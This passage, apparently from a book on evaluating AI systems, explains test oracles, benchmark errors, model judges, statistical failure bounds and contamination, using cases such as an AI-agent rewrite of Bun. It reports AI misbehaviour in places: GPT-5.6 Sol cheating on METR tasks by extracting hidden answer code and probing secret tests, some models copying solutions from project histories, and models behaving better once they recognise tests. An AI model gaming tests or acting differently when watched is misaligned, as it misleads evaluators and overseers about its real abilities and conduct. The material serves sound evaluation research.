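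For this reason, Joshi and colleagues argue that people should measure variation instead of removing it. They distinguish between getting identical text every time, getting each kind of outcome at the same rate from one day to the next, and getting the same meaning in different words. They think the last two matter more for most purposes.

Their best argument is about safety. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a hundred when it samples, a single run will usually miss it and greedy decoding may never produce it, but users who sample will still encounter it. The authors also report that some reasoning methods lose accuracy without sampling. One such method generates several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, which doesn't help if every chain is the same.

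These are good objections to greedy decoding, but not to batch-invariant kernels. An operator can use those kernels and still sample at a temperature of 1 with a new seed each time. The answers then vary according to the model's probabilities, and anyone with the seed and the same setup can reproduce a particular answer exactly. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than numerical noise. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether exact reproducibility is worth the loss of speed.

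Whichever kernels a tester uses, one sampled run is one draw from a distribution of possible results, so averaging over many runs gives a more stable estimate. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues had the DeepSeek model with the 9.15-point spread on AIME'24 answer each problem 16 times with sampling. Its average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six hardware settings. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

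Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling several times and reporting the average accuracy, average length and margin of error, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. The number of repetitions needed depends on how rare the failures are and how small a difference the tester needs to detect. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required, because answering every problem 64 times takes roughly 64 times as much as answering it once.

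## Deciding whether an output is right

A test oracle is whoever or whatever decides whether an output is right. If a language model answers the same question 64 times, an oracle has to decide which answers are right. For the tax program, the oracle can be the tax rule and a pocket calculator.

Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that testers often lack such an oracle. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Engineers simulate an unbuilt bridge because they don't know how it would behave, so they have no correct answers to compare the results with. Other programs produce more output than anyone can check. The letter scanner at the Department for Work and Pensions processes about 25,000 documents a day. If each result took a member of staff two minutes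 to check, checking them all would take 833 hours a day, the work of more than 100 people.

Weyuker did not conclude that people should give up testing such programs. One remedy she discussed was to have someone else write a second program for the same job and compare the outputs.

### Four kinds of oracle

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes what a tester did to a system and what happened next, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if not. A partial oracle gives an answer for only some tests. They compare real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right and that nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Neither property is enough on its own, because an oracle that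 rejects every output is sound and one that accepts every output is complete. In general, an oracle can't have both properties, but testers can still use an oracle that is only partly correct.

Barr and colleagues sort the research into four groups:

- Specified oracles come from a formal specification, such as the tax rule.
- Derived oracles come from something else that carries information about correct behaviour, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation.
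- Implicit oracles detect faults that are obvious whatever the program is for, such as a crash.
- Human oracles are people, who decide when no automated oracle is available.

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. The largest group, 317, was about specified oracles, which judge outputs against a formal specification, and only 56 were about coping without an automated oracle. Yet they report that most testers in industry had no formal specification and had to check outputs by hand.

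Nobody can write a specified oracle that decides whether a letter is urgent. An implicit oracle catches little, because a sorter can label every letter "not urgent" without crashing. The remaining options are human judgment and derived oracles.

### Changing the sender's name

Metamorphic testing derives an oracle from a known relationship between the correct outputs for different inputs. For example, if a program taxes income above 10,000 at 20%, adding 100 to any income above that level should add 20 to the tax. A tester can check this without knowing the correct tax for either income.

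For the letter sorter, one such relationship is that changing the sender's name must not change the urgency. A tester could copy 1,000 real letters, changing only the sender's name in each copy, then run the sorter on all 2,000 letters and count the pairs whose labels differ.

Suppose 12 pairs have different labels. Both letters in a pair have the same correct label, so exactly one of the sorter's two labels is wrong. The tester has found 12 errors without deciding whether any letter is urgent. If the sorter samples its answers at random, some pairs might differ even if names have no effect, so the tester should also run the original letters through the sorter twice. If about 12 labels change between those two runs, the names are probably not the cause.

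Even if all 1,000 pairs match, the sorter could still be wrong about every urgent letter, since a sorter that always returns "not urgent" would pass. It might also respond differently to names the tester didn't try, or to things that tend to go with a name, such as an address or a way of writing English, which the copies left unchanged. The assumption that changing the name shouldn't change the label may also be wrong. If the sorter looks up senders in a list of people known to be at risk, changing the name should sometimes change the label.

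Testers can add relationships that a sorter would fail if it gave every letter the same label. For example, adding "The bailiffs are coming tomorrow morning" to a letter about a new address should change its label to "urgent". Each relationship covers another small part of what people mean by urgency, and someone who understands the job has to think of it.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Differential testing derives an oracle from a second program by giving both programs the same input and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ when only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. If they agree, both programs may be right, or they may share a mistake.

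Translating a program into another language seems ideal for this, because the old version can serve as the second program. In May 2026 AI agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time worked through 535,496 lines of Zig, and that the new version was ready to merge after 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic.

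The main oracle for the Rust version of Bun was Bun's existing test suite, rather than a side-by-side comparison with the old version. The suite could test both versions because it was written in TypeScript, which neither version was written in. On Debian Linux it made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests. Sumner merged the Rust version after it passed the whole suite on every platform, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

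The Rust version still had 19 known faults that the Zig version did not, and the team has since fixed them all. Many came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one line checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig does both every time, but Rust leaves this kind of check out of the version users receive, so the file was never added and a feature for web developers broke. The version programmers use to find faults worked correctly. In another case, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

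One test failed because Bun had improved. It gave Bun a file with 25,000 tables nested inside each other and passed only if Bun reported an error. The Rust version needed less of a certain kind of memory, so it read the file without an error.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Bun's developers, but the question is fair. Sumner himself reports that the first Rust release fixes 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig release despite the test suite.

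More than a million checks are good evidence that Bun's Rust rewrite behaves like the old program in the situations they cover. They are much weaker evidence about other situations, and they can't show that the old behaviour was right. The AI agents that did the rewrite copied at least one old mistake, in the code that stores long filenames. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* advises teams that want to copy the project to have an extremely robust test suite, "so when the test suite passes, you know it works", but that conclusion is too strong.

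Later evidence is mixed. Prisma, which runs customers' software on Bun, found that the Rust version did better than the stable release under the conditions it cares about, a narrower test than the full suite. Bun's release notes for version 1.4.1 list at least 14 faults that were new in version 1.4.0, the first Rust release. One made web requests with a timeout of four seconds or less fail too early. The notes do not attribute these faults to the translation, and the release contained many other changes.

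Bun's developers also use Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, as a reference for how Bun should behave. Bun 1.4 added 1,517 tests from Node's suite. But a reference program can be wrong too. When Bun opened a secure connection, it sometimes checked the server's identity against a name the caller supplied separately, instead of the name in the web address. One part of Node did the same, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. Bun's developers now describe this as an insecure default and have changed it.

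### Errors in the answer keys

Sumner could judge the translation against tests that Bun's developers had built up over years of use. People who compare AI models usually rely on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks, each with an oracle. Several recent audits have measured how often those oracles are wrong.

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is based on a problem that someone fixed in an open-source project. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes the project's tests. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the collection in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks and found serious flaws in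 at least 59.4 percent of them.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of solving the problem. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not cover. For example, one description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three faults. The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

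OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a good model often failed, so the figure of 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. That figure amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500 in the benchmark. The audit was also much better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. A model usually passes a task with lenient tests, so few such tasks would have been among the 138.

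OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and models may have guessed some of the unstated requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, which is why Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models,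 had already dropped the benchmark.

Even in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, a benchmark can contain errors. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

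Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and 10 of them reject every correct solution. They cause 10 of the 50 failures of a model that passes 50 tasks, and 10 of the 15 failures of a model that passes 85. Differences between good models may then depend mostly on how they handle the broken tasks.

### Models as judges

Tests can run a program, but they can't determine whether a letter is urgent, so developers often use a language model as the judge. The model receives the letter, the sorter's label and written instructions, and returns "right" or "wrong". This is cheap enough to do for every letter.

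The Bun project used model judges as well as tests. At least two copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught serious memory faults in code that looked plausible and compiled, but both they and the test suite missed the 19 known faults.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough comparison of model and human judges. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review judged 200 to be broken. Panels of five engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken. The agent review therefore missed at least 49 of the tasks that the engineers considered broken, or about a fifth. The largest difference was over lenient tests, which the engineers named as the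 main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1 percent. The engineers may have been wrong about some tasks, and neither group reviewed the 445 that the filter had not flagged.

Epoch AI also used models for the first check. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the findings before any scores changed. Both projects used models for much of the searching and left the final decisions to people.

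### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If people know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct for it. Let p be the true share of correct outputs. The judge's sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. The outputs it passes are a mixture of correct ones and wrong ones that it missed:

observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

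Solving for p gives

p = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and it passes 80 percent of a sorter's labels. The share of labels that are correct is then p = (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.7/0.8, or 87.5 percent. The judge's pass rate is too low because correct labels far outnumber wrong ones, so it mistakenly rejects more labels than it mistakenly accepts.

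The two error rates usually come from a sample that people have labelled, and the result depends heavily on them. If the judge's sensitivity is actually 0.85, the same observed rate means that 93.3 percent of the labels are correct. The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new outputs as it did on the labelled sample. This can fail if, for example, a new sorter writes more persuasive explanations for its wrong labels. Sometimes the failure is visible because the formula gives an impossible result. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, for example, an observed pass rate of 95 percent gives a p of 106 percent.

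Asking the judge repeatedly helps only with some mistakes. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle that does clearly better than a coin flip can give any desired level of confidence if the tester samples it often enough. If a judge is right about a particular letter 60 percent of the time, the majority of 101 answers will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if the judge has misunderstood what counts as an emergency and is right about another letter only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time.

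### When failures are rarer than the judge's mistakes

Suppose a letter-sorting agent does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 cases. A judge catches every such failure but also wrongly flags 1 percent of good outputs. Among a million outputs, the judge flags all 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 good outputs, so only about 1 percent of the outputs it flags are failures.

The correction formula works in principle but is impractical. The judge flags 1.0099 percent of cases as failures, and it would flag 1 percent if the agent never failed. To distinguish these two rates, the tester has to know the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 points takes about 4 million outputs that people have confirmed to be good. Anyone who could check that many outputs by hand could count the failures directly, without the judge.

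The judge is still useful for deciding which outputs people should read. In this example, staff could find all 100 failures by checking the 10,099 outputs it reported instead of all one million. A real judge would miss some failures, however, and those would be scattered among nearly 990,000 outputs that nobody had read, so the number of failures staff found would be only a minimum.

For some failures, a simple rule can replace the judge. If the office has a list of addresses the agent may use, ordinary code can check the address on every outgoing letter against the list and raise almost no false alarms. This works for "sent to an address outside the department", but not for "gave the sender bad advice".

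### A correct verdict on the wrong question

Even an oracle that makes no mistakes can check for something other than what people care about. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests.

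METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
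| Not at all, discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these ways of scoring cheating a robust measurement. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The secret tests may have correctly recorded whether each submission passed, but a pass obtained by cheating does not show how well the model can do long software tasks, which is what METR wanted to know.

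Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality people want to know about. It can be poor even if nobody cheats. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, 20 of them urgent because the sender could soon lose their home, and experts have labelled every letter correctly. One sorter finds 10 of the urgent letters and flags no others, which makes it 99 percent accurate. Another finds 19 but also flags 60 ordinary letters, which makes it 93.9 percent accurate. If the office wants to reach people before they lose their homes, it should probably choose the second sorter despite its lower accuracy.

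The share of urgent letters each sorter finds would be a better measure than accuracy, but it still measures labels and not what happens to the people who wrote the letters. Putting an urgent letter at the front of the queue doesn't help its writer if the staff who could stop an eviction have gone home. The office could follow up a sample of eviction cases to find out how many people got help in time. If the sorter with the better score doesn't get help to more people in time, the office needs a different test.

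## What tested outputs say about untested ones

Suppose an office has chosen the right test and has an oracle that never makes a mistake. The office runs 10,000 letters through its sorter and finds no failures. It still has to decide what to expect from untested letters. A short calculation gives an answer, but its assumptions are often false.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

Let p be the failure rate, the share of inputs in real use that the system gets wrong. If each test input is an independent random draw from real use, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

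(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than 5 in 100 such runs of n tests would end without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients, because some surgeons were claiming to have no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can't rule out a death rate of 3 percent.

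For 10,000 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03 percent, so a service that handles 1.2 billion requests a year could fail up to about 360,000 times a year. This estimate multiplies the number of requests by the failure rate, a method that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) offers as a first approximation for independent requests under fixed conditions. The service may never fail, but nobody can tell that from 10,000 passes. Lowering the limit to one expected failure a year would take 3.6 billion passes, three times the number of real requests in a year.

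The bound is much more useful for common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that requiring 299 harmless answers in a row leaves less than a 5 percent chance of approving a system with a 1 percent harm rate. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that test, but it would need nearly 3,000 requests to give the same assurance for a harm rate of 0.1 percent.

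Small programs with an automatic oracle are also easy to test many times. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, cites a result that 4.61 million passes support a failure rate of at most one in a million with 99 percent confidence. His test environment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so 32 cores would run that many in less than eight minutes. Within a day, they could test a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values on all of its roughly 134 million possible inputs. That would make sampling unnecessary, but nobody can test a program on every possible letter.

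### Reliability too high to test

Requirements for critical aircraft software often allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this limit because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They also calculate what t hours without a failure show to someone who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. If the rate is λ, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Someone who starts out considering every rate equally plausible gives each one this weight after the test. The average chance of surviving another s hours is then

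∫e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ / ∫e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s), where both integrals run from 0 to infinity.

A system that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of surviving the same length of time again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

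Running many copies at once saves time, but not nearly enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It fails about once in 10^10 hours. They calculate how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure:

| Copies running at once | Average wait for the first failure |
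|---|---|
| 1 | 10^10 hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A good estimate of the failure rate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

Fixing each failure and continuing to test doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 time units during testing, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Testing time therefore grew from 22 to 70 times the average time between failures. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error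 only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If an input arrives once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time they calculate falls to 16 days. Language models are closer to this case than aircraft controls are, since a tester can send a model thousands of stored requests at once.

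Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made much longer tests feasible. They think doubts about whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted then matter more. They also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Running 3.6 billion tests on a language model would be expensive, but judging all the answers correctly would probably be harder.

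### New prompts or more runs

A tester who can't afford many new letters might run the same ones repeatedly. If the sorter's answers vary between runs, each prompt i has its own probability x_i of a correct answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the variance of the average score depends on n, the number of prompts, and k, the number of runs per prompt:

Var(score) = (B + W/k)/n

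B is the variance of x_i between prompts, which is large if some prompts are much harder than others. W is the average of x_i(1 − x_i), the variance between runs of the same prompt. Running each prompt more times reduces only W/k, while adding prompts reduces both parts.

In Miller's example, the probabilities x_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The standard deviation of the score is then:

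| Prompts | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

In this example, running 100 prompts forever is no better than running 300 prompts once.

Repeats can help even less in practice. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times per prompt style. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of problems, so the repeats mostly confirmed the first result. Unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error by 14 percent for the median model and by 23 percent for the most variable one. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature, and repeats would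 help more at higher temperatures.

Treating every run as a separate test makes the results look too certain. For the median model in this experiment, the margin of error for new problems came out about half as wide as it should have been. With correct margins, the data could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. Counting repeated runs as separate tests can also make the 3/n bound too low. If a sorter always gives the same letter the same label, then 1,000 letters run ten times each count as 1,000 tests rather than 10,000, and the bound is 0.3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

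Testing near-copies of a prompt also adds little information about untested prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school mathematics problems generated from templates, with many variants per template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The effect depends on how similar the related tasks are. Programming tasks from the same software project have much less in common than variants of one template, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

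Repeats are more useful for comparing two systems on the same prompts, because hard prompts are usually hard for both and much of the variation between prompts cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that the remaining variation then usually comes more from differences between runs than between prompts. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for testers to distinguish the difference from noise if they treat the scores as unrelated. If testers compare the models problem by problem and average over repeated answers, they can detect differences as small as 2 to 4 points.

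Repeats also show how a system treats one particular prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority safety verdict of 20 runs for 92.5 percent of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95 percent. A few repeats can be worthwhile because someone has to write and check each new prompt. Zhou, Wen and colleagues estimate that repetition became worthwhile on their benchmark once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 generated answers.

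### Stopping at a convenient moment

The 3/n bound assumes that the tester chose n in advance. Suppose a sorter fails on 1 percent of letters, and a tester wants to see 299 passes in a row. The chance that the first 299 letters all pass is just under 5 percent. But if the tester dismisses each failure as a fluke and restarts the count, the sorter will eventually pass 299 in a row, after about 1,900 letters on average. Someone who sees only those last 299 results will conclude that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

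Looking at results early causes a milder version of this problem. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates tests of a fair coin, using a method that should wrongly call the coin unfair 5 percent of the time. A tester who checks after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, and stops at the first apparently significant result, wrongly calls the coin unfair 16.5 percent of the time, because each check is another opportunity to be misled by chance.

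Anytime-valid tests stay reliable whenever the tester looks or stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as bets against a claim, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Large winnings are then evidence against the claim. For example, a tester might bet against the claim that a sorter fails on at least 1 percent of letters:

- The tester starts with a stake of 1.
- Each pass multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
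- Each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

If the failure rate is exactly 1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the tester neither gains nor loses on average. If the rate is higher, the tester loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every letter, and stop and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a true claim.

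If there are no failures, an anytime-valid test requires 332 passes instead of 299, a small increase for being able to stop at any time. A failure doesn't end the test, but it adds about 254 passes to the number required. In the coin simulation, an anytime-valid test raised a false alarm only 3.1 percent of the time.

### Test inputs and real inputs

The mathematics so far covers new inputs only if the tests are drawn from the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability differs from one user to another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

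Even an excellent test score can leave a learned model's behaviour on unusual inputs undetermined. For the 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on pixelated or unusually low-contrast images. A tester with only the ordinary images could not have known which classifier to choose for a blurry camera.

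*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that uses a language model to extract information about patients' lives, such as their housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. A clinic that mainly needs one of the weakest categories should therefore expect much lower agreement than the average.

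An office can reduce this problem by testing its sorter on a random sample of its own recent letters. Ashmore also suggests testing on several plausible distributions when nobody is sure which is right. But next winter's letters may be about a new benefit or a new scam, and no sample from this year will include those.

### Test problems in the training data

Contamination means that a model encountered the test problems or their answers during training. Suppose a model can solve 70 percent of new problems and has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 problems in a test. Its expected score is 79 percent. The extra nine points come from the memorised answers, which don't help it solve new problems.

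In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested models on new problems they had written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark that had been public for years. Some models were up to 8 percent less accurate on the new problems, although many of the strongest models showed little change. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops.

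Testing a model on new problems is the simplest protection against contamination. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used the 100 most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode, but acknowledge that this limits contamination without ruling it out. An office's letters from this week have an advantage over public benchmarks because they can't have been in the model's training data. They lose that advantage if the office uses them to train the next version.

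### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI's warning was that o3 may have behaved better because it recognised tests. It came from joint work with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In September 2025 they reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that this awareness itself reduces covert actions.

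If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its passes in those tests should not count as evidence of how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests but recognises 20.6 percent of them. The other 7,940 passes give an upper limit of 0.038 percent on its failure rate, which is hardly worse than the limit from all 10,000. But researchers usually detect this awareness from what a model writes in its reasoning. If the model also recognised the other tests but didn't write this down, none of the 10,000 passes would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

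Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real requests. This is fairly easy for a letter sorter, since a test letter can be a real letter. It is harder for an agent with access to email and payments, because testers have to build a convincing imitation of both to see whether the agent misuses them.

### Changes since the test

An attempt to fix a fault can make a system worse, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much worse. To be confident that a safety-critical program is even as reliable as it was before its last failure, people need to be confident that the fix introduced no new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain that confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

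A strict tester of a language model would therefore start from scratch after every retraining and every change to the software that serves the model. This is impractical for most developers, so they rerun a fixed set of tests and look for differences. Wang's method suits this because it compares two versions on the same prompts and averages over several runs. It can show that a new version isn't much worse on those prompts, but those prompts may not trigger rare failures.

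Testing many versions raises the chance of approving a bad one. If each test has a 5 percent chance of approving a bad version, and a developer tests 14 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51 percent. Using an anytime-valid test for each version doesn't prevent this unless the developer also requires stronger evidence for later versions.

### Too few hard tasks

The most difficult tasks often matter most, but benchmarks contain few of them. Only 5 of the 228 tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer.

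Even if a model passed all five, the upper limit on its failure rate for such tasks would be 45 percent. (This is the exact value, from solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, because the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few tests.) The other 223 tasks help only if performance on short tasks predicts performance on long ones. That is plausible up to a point, but a two-day task gives a model many more chances to lose track of its goal or build on an early mistake. New tasks of this length are also expensive, because timing one means paying a skilled person for at least two working days.

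### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test with no failures provides more information than the number of passes. Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, use this extra information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, even if it never gives that answer in the test. They then look at the largest of these probabilities and how quickly those grow with the number of prompts.

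Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^10 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^7 chance. The exponent has fallen from 10 to 7, so it has been multiplied by 0.7. If every further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 0.7 again, the worst of 10,000 prompts has a chance of 1 in 10^4.9, or about 1 in 80,000, and the worst of 100,000 has a chance of about 1 in 2,700. A developer could predict this from the first 1,000 prompts, even though none of them produced a harmful answer.

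Jones and colleagues support this pattern with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled, and covered behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

This improves on the 3/n bound, which treats a near miss the same as a perfectly safe answer. But the forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, and that the worst cases continue the pattern of the merely bad ones. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain rare phrase, the probabilities for ordinary prompts don't reveal it. For a long series of actions, even estimating the probability of each kind of harm is difficult.

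### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures deliberately. A tool that sent malformed input exposed Heartbleed, which had gone unnoticed through two years of ordinary traffic. A targeted search can find in minutes a failure that random testing would miss for years, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the tester chose inputs that were likely to fail.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues combine this kind of search with anytime-valid betting. Their automated auditor looks for a failure mode, which they define as a group that makes up at least 5 percent of inputs and on which the system's average score falls below a chosen threshold. After each result, the auditor updates its estimate of where the system is weak and tests more inputs of that kind. It bets against the claim that no failure mode exists, so it can change which inputs it tests or stop at any time without invalidating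 the result. In some experiments, an auditor given the weak group in advance could demonstrate a failure after 15 to 25 observations.

On the clinical notes, the auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low accuracy, even though it had no category labels for the notes. The method used far fewer observations than auditing plans fixed in advance.

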